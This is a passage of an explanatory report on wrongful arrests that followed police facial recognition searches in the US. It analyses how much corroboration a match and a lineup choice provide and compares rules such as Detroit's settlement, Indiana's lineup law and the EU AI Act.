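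Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. The only other investigative step Reason identifies is a photo lineup, which police showed to the witness and the witness's brother. Richardson spent 86 days in jail, 33 in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville, before prosecutors dropped the charges. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office replied that it is wrong to assume facial recognition was the deciding factor.

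After someone tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, an investigator ran a search with grainy surveillance pictures, and the software flagged Robert Dillon, who lived and worked 300 miles away. Argueta and colleagues list his case among those in which a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup. Reason's report gives neither Dillon's rank among the candidates nor his score. Allen's social media post *Florida police arrested a Fort Myers crabber at his door* (2026) puts the score at 93%, but it is weak evidence for that figure. Without his rank, this case too shows only that police trusted a match.

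Dillon told police that he had been more than 300 miles away. The match was the key evidence they used against his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). If nobody had checked the alibi, the distance should have made police doubt the match, because a man who lives that far from the crime is less likely to be the culprit than a local man with the same score. Dillon was later cleared, and in June 2026 he sued the Jacksonville Beach police and others with the ACLU's help.

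### What the records say about rank

| Person | Rank or score | What police added to the match | What pointed the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Ninth of 243 on one list, absent from another | Lineup shown to someone who had only watched the video | Newer licence photograph not matched; unrelated license plate |
| Porcha Woodruff | Not established | Lineup shown to the victim | Pregnancy missing from the victim's description |
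| Christopher Gatlin | One of several; rank not established | Lineup in which a detective prompted the victim | No link to the station; victim first pointed to another man |
| Angela Lipps | Not established | Comparison with licence and social media pictures | Bank records; build and tattoos, according to her lawsuit |
| Jalil Richardson | Score of 85%; rank not established | Lineup shown to two people | Time cards; home 400 miles away |
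| Robert Dillon | Score of 93%, according to a social media post; rank not established | Lineup | Home and job 300 miles away |

Some of the last five may well have ranked first, but these records don't establish that or show whether the real culprit was in the gallery.

Police can also arrest the wrong person after a correct match, an error that no improvement in rank-one accuracy would prevent. In July 2024, Miami police searched with a picture of a bank customer and correctly identified him as Jason Vernau. But he had cashed a legitimate $1,500 check on the same day that someone else cashed a fraudulent one for $36,000, and the bank had given police the wrong clip. Vernau spent three days in jail. According to his lawyer, police never checked the time of his transaction or his bank accounts.

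### Mobile Fortify

Police in these cases had weeks or months to check a match before an arrest. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers have much less time when they use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that scans a person's face and returns a result on the spot.

The app returned two different names for a woman whom officers had detained during an immigration raid in Oregon, and both were wrong. 404 Media obtained testimony about the case from an official of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that developed the app, and reported it in *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. Because the names differed, officers could tell that at least one was wrong without knowing her real name. They could not have done so if the app had returned only one name.

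One possible explanation is that her photograph wasn't in the gallery, and a slight change of angle or lighting put a different stranger first in the results. Another is that the pictures were too poor for the app to find her. The testimony concerns one woman, so it can't show how often the app is wrong.

404 Media reports that ICE told lawmakers the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. In a November 2025 letter to the Department of Homeland Security, the privacy group EPIC (2025) and other organizations wrote that agents can apparently treat a match as definitive even when other evidence contradicts it. The groups relied on press reports for this claim, and they want ICE to stop using the app.

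The department's own documents, as cited in the letter, are more cautious. A 2023 directive forbids officers to use a facial recognition identification as the sole basis for enforcement, though EPIC asked whether the directive was still in force. CBP says it checks other sources, such as identity documents, when there is a problem with a match in its own work. Privacy officers at ICE and CBP decided that existing privacy assessments covered the app, which EPIC disputes. These documents describe the agencies' general position and do not respond to the report about the woman in Oregon.

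If agents do treat the result as definitive, a wrong name is harder to correct than it was in the police cases. Detectives in the Williams case at least had a lead report with instructions to investigate further. An officer who trusts the app over a birth certificate has already rejected one of the documents most likely to show that the identification is wrong.

### How officers described results

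In an investigation published in January 2025, The Washington Post identified 75 police departments that use face searches, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which the searches led to arrests. The records of 17 were too vague to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. Among the other 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most of these cases, the officers broke their department's rules.

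In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". In another, officers wrote that they had used facial recognition software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief. *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024) describes an Indiana case in which a detective wrote that he had used Clearview AI's software "to positively identify the female suspect". Police obtained an arrest warrant on that basis alone.

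The figure of 15 out of 23 counts departments, not arrests, so a department that made one such arrest counts the same as one that made fifty. Departments that keep and share detailed records may also differ from the rest. An arrest made without corroboration can still be correct. The Post found four such arrests in Florence, Kentucky, where one of the four people pleaded guilty to theft while the other cases were still pending. The local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use common sense. In November 2026, a federal judge allowed a wrongful-arrest suit against a Florence detective to proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

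The findings are strong evidence that many departments ignored their own rules at least some of the time. The wording of the reports also suggests that some officers didn't think of the search result as a lead, but it doesn't show whether they had seen a rank, a score or just a name.

### Counting wrongful arrests

In April 2024, Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, wrote that at least seven known wrongful arrests in the United States had followed incorrect face search results. The Post counted eight in January 2025. The ACLU's count was 14 by April 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, and by June, Reason reported at least 15 since 2019.

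These counts don't all use the same definition. The Post's count includes Vernau, whom the software identified correctly, but a list of arrests caused by false matches would leave him out. The increase also doesn't show that wrongful arrests are becoming more common, because old cases are still being discovered. The ACLU's fourteenth person, Kimberlee Williams, was arrested in Oklahoma in 2021 on a Maryland warrant. Her lawyers say she had never been to Maryland and spent six months in jail.

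The true number is probably higher. Police and prosecutors rarely say when they have used a face search, and the Post found that only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure. In Gatlin's case, the complaint said only that he "has been identified". Someone who pleads guilty, or whose charges a prosecutor quietly drops, may never learn that their name came from a face search.

Calculating an error rate also requires the total number of searches or resulting arrests, and nobody has a full count of either in the United States. Most departments don't have to report that they use the technology, and few keep good records. Suppose, hypothetically, that face searches led to 20,000 arrests and 15 are known to be wrongful, a rate of 0.075%. If only one wrongful arrest in 20 becomes public, the real number is 300, or 1.5%. We can't determine from the known cases which rate is closer to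 the truth.

The choice of denominator matters even when the count is complete. Police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces in a live trial and received 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. They reported the errors as 0.0009% of faces scanned. The same eight errors are 3.8% of alerts, a figure more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. For arrests after a retrospective search, the most useful figure would be the share in which police arrested the wrong person.

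The known cases are also a poor basis for estimating racial bias in the software. Seven of the eight people in the Post's count are Black, which fits laboratory findings of higher false positive rates for some groups. But the proportion also depends on whom police search for, whose photographs are in the gallery and which cases become public.

### Whether the software or the police are to blame

Many police officers and people in the industry blame investigators for these arrests. James Craig, Detroit's police chief when his officers arrested Williams, called the case "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". After Woodruff sued, the department defended the software and blamed the way a detective had handled the lineup. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) faults police for treating candidates as probable cause. Jacksonville's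 sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if an officer brought him a facial recognition hit as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office".

The Post concluded that police could probably have cleared most of the eight people before arresting them by checking alibis, comparing tattoos or following up physical evidence. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another potential suspect. The town later paid Parks $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

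Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* suggests that the software is "too good at its job" because it finds people who look so much like the culprit that witnesses pick them out. On this view, the mistake occurs when someone treats resemblance as identity.

Police also say that face searches solve crimes, and credit them with helping to identify people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021. That investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions. Investigators also had phone location data and social media posts, so the case is a good example of a search used as a lead. In Britain, the Home Office reported that live facial recognition helped London's Metropolitan Police find people in cases associated with 962 arrests over a year. Neither figure measures how many of these people police would have found anyway, and the British figure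 covers only live facial recognition.

Supporters could add that police arrested innocent people long before they had this software. Mistaken witness identifications contributed to 986 American exonerations since 1989, more than a quarter of the total, according to a registry that the Post cites. A fair assessment would therefore compare face searches with whatever police would otherwise have done, which isn't possible from a count of wrongful arrests alone.

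Critics reply that police departments and vendors could have foreseen this misuse, so it should count as part of the system's performance. Warnings that a result is only a lead have been standard for years. The ACLU of Maryland says that in most of the known cases, police had received such a warning and arrested an innocent person anyway. In Louisiana, a police agency had signed a contract acknowledging that officers must verify Clearview AI's results, but it still obtained a warrant for Randal Quran Reid from a false match alone. Reid, who lived in Georgia and had never been to Louisiana, spent nearly a week in jail.

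Wessler concludes that cities should ban police from using facial recognition. His cases prove that warnings can fail, but they can't show how often, because no wrongful arrest occurs when a detective heeds the warning and clears an innocent person. He also acknowledges that nobody knows why the warnings fail. Poor training, trust in computers and pressure to close cases are plausible reasons, and each would call for a different remedy.

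The software's performance is also hard to separate from the reviewer's. Argueta and colleagues describe a study by Clothier and colleagues that compared candidate lists from older and newer algorithms. The more accurate algorithms produced more confusing lookalikes. With those lists, examiners found the right person less often when that person was listed, and were worse at rejecting the whole list when the person wasn't. This is direct evidence for a possibility that White and colleagues' experiment couldn't test.

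A detective who doesn't check whether a suspect was at work is responsible for that failure, whatever the software returned. But a city deciding whether to let its police use face searches needs to predict what its officers will do. The critics have the better argument on that question, because an accuracy figure that depends on careful detectives is of little use if many detectives aren't careful.

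Detroit shows why better rules for reviewers may not be enough to prevent wrongful arrests. In a filing from another wrongful-arrest suit, published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Detroit police say that the case that led to Williams's arrest predated their 2019 policy. They say the policy limits face searches to the most violent crimes and requires a second analyst to agree with the first and a supervisor to approve the lead before a detective sees it. Woodruff was arrested more than three years after the department adopted that policy.

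## What must support a candidate before an arrest

Detroit's 2019 policy required a second analyst to agree with the first, but both were judging how alike two faces looked. If an innocent candidate closely resembles the culprit, careful people can all agree on the match and still be wrong. Before arresting anyone, police therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on the resemblance.

### The test of independence

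An opinion article in Eurasia Review proposes testing a case by removing the name that the algorithm suggested from the file and checking what reliable evidence still connects that person to the crime. The test works only if police also remove everything else that rests on the candidate's resemblance to the probe, including the reviewer's opinion, the detective's own comparison of the photographs and often a witness's choice from a lineup.

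Taken literally, the test would remove too much. Police who request a candidate's phone records after a face search would never have asked for them without it, yet the records can still be good evidence. What matters is what the evidence shows, not what prompted police to look for it. A detective can suppose that the candidate is an innocent lookalike and ask how likely the same evidence would then be. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, turns this into a calculation:

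odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the candidate is the culprit ÷ chance of the evidence if the candidate is an innocent lookalike).

Suppose a first candidate has a 40% chance of being the right person, and phone records show that his phone was outside the shop at the time of the theft. If such records would place 80% of culprits there but only 1% of innocent lookalikes (both figures are invented), the chance rises to about 98%. Suppose instead that the detective has no phone records but compares the two photographs and thinks they match. If he would think so for 90% of culprits and 80% of lookalikes, the chance rises only to about 43%.

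The value of location records, such as phone data, card payments and licence plate readings, depends on how many innocent people they would also fit. A record that a candidate was in Detroit on the day of a Detroit theft means little if he lives there, but a card payment in the shop next door five minutes earlier would mean a lot. Police also need to know who was carrying the phone or driving the car. The same records can clear someone, as Angela Lipps's bank records did, so police should look for them before an arrest instead of leaving that to a defense lawyer.

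A confirmed alibi can rule a candidate out, but the lack of one is hardly evidence of guilt. Few innocent people can prove where they were on an ordinary day eight months earlier, a problem Christopher Gatlin faced. A false alibi is stronger evidence of guilt, although an innocent person can also give one by misremembering a date.

Physical evidence usually passes the test, because resembling the thief doesn't explain why someone's fingerprints are on the counter or the stolen watches are in their house. An unusual tattoo on the culprit's arm, if the video shows one, can also help, because the software compares only faces and few innocent lookalikes would have the same tattoo. Sex and approximate age add much less, since the faces at the top of a candidate list often already share them with the probe.

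An officer's own comparison of photographs shouldn't count as support for an arrest, even if the officer finds new pictures of the candidate on social media. The comparison is still worth doing because it can reveal a difference that rules the candidate out.

Whether a witness's identification is independent of the search depends on how police obtain it. If a coworker watches the original video and names someone before hearing about the search, the identification is fairly independent, because the coworker could have named anybody. If police show the coworker the candidate's picture and ask whether it is the same man, they have suggested the answer. According to Wessler, something similar happened in Nijeer Parks's case in New Jersey, when an officer who had seen the shoplifting suspect looked at the search result and said it matched his memory.

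### Why a lineup built around a candidate is weak confirmation

A photo lineup is meant to protect an innocent suspect by placing his photo among fillers' photos. If all six faces in a lineup fit the witness's memory equally well, a witness who wrongly picks someone will pick the suspect only one time in six.

A face search undermines this protection. The software selected the candidate, perhaps from millions of people, because he looks like the culprit. Police normally choose fillers who resemble the candidate or fit the witness's description, but these fillers may still look less like the culprit than he does. The witness then picks the face closest to a memory of the culprit, which is much the same comparison that the software made. Wessler reports that Detroit's police chief acknowledged, after the city's third known wrongful arrest, that going straight from a search to a lineup can "taint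 the photo lineup".

Fitzgerald, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, contrasts face searches with fingerprints. The FBI wrongly matched a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. There was no reason for Mayfield to look like the man who left the print, so if a witness had picked him from a lineup, that would have been separate evidence. When police find a suspect through a face search, they find him because of his appearance, so a witness's choice is worth less.

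This problem is older than facial recognition. It also arises when police find someone through a sketch, or when a victim points out a stranger in the street. Thomas Haynesworth came under suspicion after a victim pointed him out in the street, and four more victims then picked him from lineups, but he was innocent. Even five witnesses can all make the same mistake if the suspect looks like the culprit.

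### The experiment by Argueta and colleagues

In an experiment reported in July 2026, Argueta and colleagues tested whether a larger gallery makes the problem worse. Each of 104 students at the University of Notre Dame learned the faces of six "culprits", one at a time, and judged a six-photo lineup after each. To learn a face, the student studied one photograph, then sorted eight others into pictures of the culprit and pictures of other men until every picture was in the right pile. After a one-minute break, the student saw the lineup photographs one by one and said whether each showed the culprit.

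Some lineups contained the culprit. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the other man whom the ArcFace algorithm ranked most similar to him in a search of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs. Each culprit's lineups used the same five fillers, who were moderately similar to him, ranking 21st to 25th among the eligible faces in the gallery of 5,000.

| Lineup | Chose the culprit | Chose the closest wrong face | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
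|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit present | 54.90% | – | 14.71% | 30.39% |
| Wrong face from 500 | – | 8.17% | 32.21% | 59.62% |
| Wrong face from 5,000 | – | 8.65% | 34.13% | 57.21% |
| Wrong face from 24,000 | – | 20.19% | 42.31% | 37.50% |

With the two smaller galleries, the closest wrong face received about a fifth of the mistaken choices, close to the one in six expected in a fair lineup. With the largest gallery, it received almost a third, and students were much more likely to choose somebody. They chose someone in 62.5% of these lineups and in 69.6% of the lineups that contained the culprit, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

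Some police forces treat witnesses who change their minds as less reliable. Leaving out the trials in which students changed their minds made little difference, and students still chose the wrong face from the largest gallery 18.27% of the time.

The results for confidence are less clear. Students who chose someone rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and the averages were as follows.

| Lineup | Average confidence after choosing someone |
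|---|---|
| Culprit present | 7.46 |
| Wrong face from 500 | 5.80 |
| Wrong face from 5,000 | 5.44 |
| Wrong face from 24,000 | 6.18 |

Students were, on average, more confident with the gallery of 24,000 than with the gallery of 5,000, but not significantly more confident than with the gallery of 500. Argueta and colleagues conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, a stronger claim than these figures support. The averages also include students who chose fillers, so they don't isolate confidence in the wrong face. A judge still can't assume that a confident witness is right, because some students who were wrong were also confident.

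Students chose the culprit in 54.90% of the lineups that contained him. They chose the closest wrong face from the largest gallery in 20.19% of the lineups that contained it, so a choice multiplies the odds that the candidate is the culprit by about 2.7. For the gallery of 500, it multiplies them by 6.7. The starting chances below come from earlier invented examples of a first candidate when a fifth or half of the people searched for are enrolled, and of a first candidate whom a reviewer has accepted without seeing the ranking.

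| Chance that the candidate is right before the lineup | After a witness chooses him (gallery of 500) | After a witness chooses him (gallery of 24,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 56% | 34% |
| 40% | 82% | 64% |
| 82% | 97% | 93% |

A lineup choice is therefore weak evidence, but it has some value. It can't make a poor lead reliable, since a candidate with a 16% chance of being the right person is still probably innocent after a witness picks him from the lineup based on the largest gallery. A witness's failure to pick him should also count, and police should tell the judge about it. With that gallery, a candidate's chance of being the right person falls from 40% to about 27% if the witness picks a filler or nobody.

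These figures come from an experiment with students and are not estimates for real witnesses. The experiment used eight target identities, only six of which appeared in the lineups based on the largest gallery. The 20.19% figure is 21 choices in 104 trials, so one or two unusually close lookalikes could have raised it considerably. The statistical tests also treated every trial as independent, although each student contributed more than one. All the faces were of African-American men, and the researchers didn't record the students' race, so they couldn't measure how often students struggled with faces from another group.

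The students also learned the faces from photographs, with as much time as they needed, whereas a robbery victim may see a moving face for a few seconds and view a lineup months later. Weaker memories could cause more wrong choices or make witnesses more reluctant to choose anyone, so the direction of the error isn't obvious.

Police galleries can hold thousands of times as many faces as the galleries tested. Argueta and colleagues note that the search in Robert Williams's case covered about 49 million photographs, and they expect the effect to be stronger at that scale. This is plausible because a larger gallery contains closer lookalikes. But wrong choices hardly rose between 500 and 5,000 photographs, and the largest gallery came from a later version of the photo collection, which may explain part of the jump at that size. Three galleries are too few to predict the error rate for a gallery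 of millions.

In practice a reviewer usually picks the candidate, whereas the experiment always used the face ranked first. A good reviewer would reject some wrong faces before a witness saw them. But any wrong face the reviewer missed would have passed both the software's ranking and a person's check, so a witness might find it especially convincing.

### What the rules require

The American Psychological Association's guidelines, as quoted by Argueta and colleagues, advise police to have evidence that someone committed the specific crime before putting that person in a lineup. Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who identify a suspect through facial recognition can't hold a lineup unless other evidence supports the belief that the suspect committed the crime.

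The law's main strength is its timing, because a witness who has picked an innocent man may later remember his face instead of the culprit's, and another lineup can't undo that. But the provision that Argueta and colleagues quote sets no standard for how strong the other evidence must be. A detective might point to an old conviction or a similar build, and neither would do much to distinguish the culprit from a lookalike.

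Under the 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit, as Eurasia Review describes it, Detroit police can't base a lineup on the search result alone, or seek an arrest warrant with only a search result and the resulting lineup choice. Detectives must document independent, reliable evidence, and a supervisor must review it. According to Fitzgerald, a 2023 police directive had already barred arrests based solely on a match and an eyewitness. It also required officers to disclose when the candidate's photograph was taken, which could have revealed the expired licence in Williams's case.

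Most other rules are weaker. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) separates state laws that deal with probable cause from those that limit searches to serious or violent crimes. The limits on searches reduce their number but don't make any match more reliable. Washington, Colorado and Alabama prohibit police from using a search result as the sole basis for probable cause, and Maine's law also requires other evidence. None of these provisions clearly prevents police from treating a search result and a witness's lineup choice as enough for probable cause.

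Maryland's 2024 law comes closer to the test of independence because it requires additional, independently obtained evidence. Virginia bars police from using a match at all to establish probable cause in a warrant application. That keeps weak evidence away from the judge, but a judge who doesn't hear about the search may not realize that a witness chose from a lineup built around a lookalike.

The United States has no federal law on lineups that follow a face search, according to Argueta and colleagues. The Department of Homeland Security's directive against relying solely on a match doesn't bind local police, who made most of the known wrongful arrests. The Justice Department advises examining several top candidates when choosing a lead, but that advice doesn't cover what must support the lead.

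British police treat matches as intelligence that officers are supposed to corroborate. If a suspect disputes an identification, the official code normally requires a formal identification procedure, usually a video lineup with at least eight fillers (other people who resemble the suspect). A witness who guesses is therefore less likely to pick the suspect than in a typical American lineup, which has five fillers. The extra fillers don't solve the problem of a suspect who looks more like the culprit than any of them do.

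The European Union's AI Act instead focuses on the people who check the match. Article 14 requires systems classed as high-risk, which include police face searches, to let the people overseeing them understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate.

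The duties for such systems were due to apply from August 2026. A law that took effect that July postponed them to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Separate verification should catch some careless mistakes. But if both people compare the same faces, the second confirmation is not independent, for the same reason that the first is not. The Act's ban on decisions based solely on a match is closer to a corroboration rule. Article 5 applies it to live scanning, and Article 26 applies a similar ban to searches after the event. Under Western Australia's police policy on live scanning, an alert alone also gives officers no grounds to arrest someone or use other police powers.

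| Rule | Is a match alone enough? | Is a match plus a lineup choice enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical "lead only" policy | No | Often treated as enough |
| "Sole basis" laws, as in Washington and Colorado | No | Not clearly ruled out |
| Indiana's lineup law | Not covered by the lineup provision | Police need other evidence before the lineup |
| Detroit's settlement | No | No |
| EU Article 14 | Two people must confirm the match, unless police are exempt | Not covered |

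FISWG's draft guidance is similar to Detroit's position. Under the draft, police should not corroborate a lead solely with an eyewitness identification, according to Fitzgerald. The guidance would be professional advice, not law. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, ID Tech reports.

### The Kentucky ruling

On November 6, 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky considered whether a detective could rely on a facial recognition match alone. The detective, Ryan Kilmer of the Florence police, was investigating a man who had tried to cash a bad check. Kilmer ran a clear still from the bank's video through facial recognition, which returned a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. He wrote in the criminal complaint that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools", compared it with the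 video and concluded that the men matched. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* gives the fullest account of the case.

Osorio spent about two weeks in custody. Prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska, where he lived, when the man presented the check. He then sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

Kilmer asked for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based on the written claims before either side gathers evidence. Judge S. Chad Meredith had to assume at this stage that Osorio's allegations were true. He refused the request and let Osorio amend the complaint to allege that the detective had deliberately or recklessly misled the court that issued the warrant.

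A warrant that looks valid normally protects an officer from a claim of false arrest, but not if the officer knowingly or recklessly made false or misleading statements and the rest of the application couldn't establish probable cause. Meredith found that the alleged facts met this test. The complaint linked Osorio to the crime only through its reference to investigative tools and its claim that the photographs matched. According to ID Tech, the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

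Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. No earlier case had ruled that relying entirely on facial recognition was unconstitutional. Meredith replied that earlier rulings against unreliable evidence and misleading warrant applications were enough, and that any reasonable officer would have known better even without those rulings. He compared the detective to one who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about passersby and arrests someone based on its answer. The judge accepted that facial recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but objected to trusting either without question.

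The ruling doesn't establish that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and Meredith said that evidence gathered later could still entitle him to immunity. No one has awarded Osorio damages. The ruling is a trial court's decision, so it doesn't bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive.

It also leaves open how much corroboration is enough. Osorio's case involved no lineup, while Porcha Woodruff's did, and a federal judge in Michigan dismissed her suit. The ACLU had argued in a brief in that case that police can't rely on facial recognition as a positive identification (ACLU, 2024). The two decisions are compatible because a court can reject an arrest based on a match alone and still accept one based on a match and a lineup choice, even though that choice may add little.

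Meredith's reasoning could matter most for disclosure. An officer who writes "investigative tools" prevents the judge from asking how the search worked or what else police found. If other courts agree that this can be a material omission, officers would have a personal reason to describe the search honestly.

### Whether "lead only" and "sole basis" rules work

The Washington Post checked police records and found that officers often ignore these rules. According to Osorio, the Florence department's policy allowed facial recognition only as a source of leads, but the detective allegedly relied on it for more than that.

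An officer can obey the rule and still arrest the wrong person. Detroit's 2019 policy told officers to establish any connection to the crime through "further investigation", which a lineup satisfies. Wessler writes that police obtained the warrants for Williams, Woodruff and Michael Oliver with only a false match and a witness's choice from a lineup built around it. Robert Dillon's case in Florida followed the same pattern, with a possible match and a restaurant employee who picked his photograph, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*.

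A rule that requires officers to corroborate a match has to specify what counts as corroboration, as Detroit's settlement does. Otherwise, an officer may sincerely believe that a witness has corroborated the match by choosing the candidate from a lineup. If the rule accepted that choice as corroboration, better compliance wouldn't have prevented these arrests.

Judges can't enforce either kind of rule if police don't tell them about the face search. In a Cleveland murder investigation, Clearview AI's software returned several possible matches, including Qeyeon Tolbert. Police got a warrant to search his home and found a gun that they said was the murder weapon, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. They hadn't told the judge who issued the warrant about the face search, and another judge excluded the evidence.

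An appeals court then sent the case back because that judge hadn't properly explained his decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scrutinize Facial Recognition Tech in Warrant, Ohio Court Orders*, so it didn't decide whether the omission was serious enough to exclude the gun. If the gun is the murder weapon, it is strong physical evidence that doesn't depend on Tolbert's face. But prosecutors may be unable to use it because of how police obtained the warrant. Full disclosure therefore protects prosecutions as well as innocent people.

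Training is often missing too. Fargo's police department had given its officers no facial recognition training when it sought Lipps's arrest based on a result from a neighboring department. Rules that cover only the agency running the software miss cases like this. Officers who act on a result need training at least as much as the analysts who produce it.

A lawsuit in Reno, Nevada, shows how an officer can explain away evidence against a match. A casino's facial recognition system linked Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Killinger carried a driver's licence that met federal identity standards and showed a different name from the banned man's. According to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, the arresting officer suggested that someone at the motor vehicle department might have helped Killinger get it. A detective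 later watched police video of the banned man and saw that he wasn't Killinger. Court records show that she was told not to write a report saying the arrest was wrongful.

Killinger's lawyers argue that poor training makes the city liable, and have asked the judge to rule on this without a jury trial. The casino's security director testified that about 10% of the system's alerts were false. A former guard put the figure near 50% and described false alerts with similarity scores of 100%. The guard's account is one side's evidence in a lawsuit, but even a 10% rate of false alerts would justify checking a licence before an arrest.

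Training may not stop an officer who knows the rule but is certain he has the right man. Requiring a supervisor to check the independent evidence before anyone requests a warrant could stop him, provided the supervisor actually does so.

An auditor could measure compliance with "lead only" rules without waiting for a wrongful arrest to become public. The auditor would take a random sample of searches that produced a lead and set aside the match, the photo comparisons and any lineup choice in each file. The auditor would then count how many of the resulting arrests still had evidence connecting the person to the crime, and how many warrant applications had disclosed the search.

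### Stronger corroboration, a ban or continued use

More than 20 American jurisdictions, including Boston, Pittsburgh and San Francisco, had banned police use of facial recognition by April 2024, and Wessler wants others to follow. The uncertainty about why warnings fail supports his case, because a ban doesn't depend on knowing the cause or on every detective being careful.

A ban would also lose correct leads. When police have a clear picture but no witness who knows the culprit, a face search may be the only quick way to get a name. Without the search, they might publish the picture and ask the public for tips, which can also lead them to a lookalike. The risk is greater with software because it can find many more lookalikes than any member of the public could, but a ban wouldn't end mistakes based on appearance. It would also have to cover results from other agencies, since a department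 can act on a match without having its own software, as happened in Fargo.

The case for continuing to use facial recognition is strongest when police can check the result quickly and reliably. Eurasia Review gives the example of a live system that finds someone for whom police already have a valid warrant. Officers then only need to confirm that they have stopped the right person, which they could do with fingerprints. A search for an unknown suspect is riskier. Even if police correctly identify the person in the picture, they still need to show that this person committed the crime, as Jason Vernau's arrest in Miami demonstrated.

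Requiring stronger corroboration would let some culprits go free when the only evidence is a face on a video. A lineup choice can make such a case fairly strong if the candidate was already likely to be the right person, as in the earlier example where the chance rose from 82% to 93%. But police seldom know the starting chance, and a rule has to work for weak leads too. If the chance started at 16%, the same lineup choice would leave a two in three chance that police were about to arrest the wrong person.

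If police needed independent evidence before an arrest, they could still use the search to decide where to look. They could request records, check alibis and compare fingerprints. If none of this connected the candidate to the crime, they would have to keep investigating or leave the case open. That would harm victims, among others, but it seems more acceptable than jailing people because they look like someone else, especially since a wrong arrest can also end the search for the culprit.

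Whether such a rule is better than a ban depends mainly on whether the department follows the rule. Detroit has a stronger case for keeping the technology than a department with no written policy, because its settlement specifies what detectives must find and requires a supervisor to review it. The public has little reason to trust a department with face searches if its files don't show what supported each arrest.
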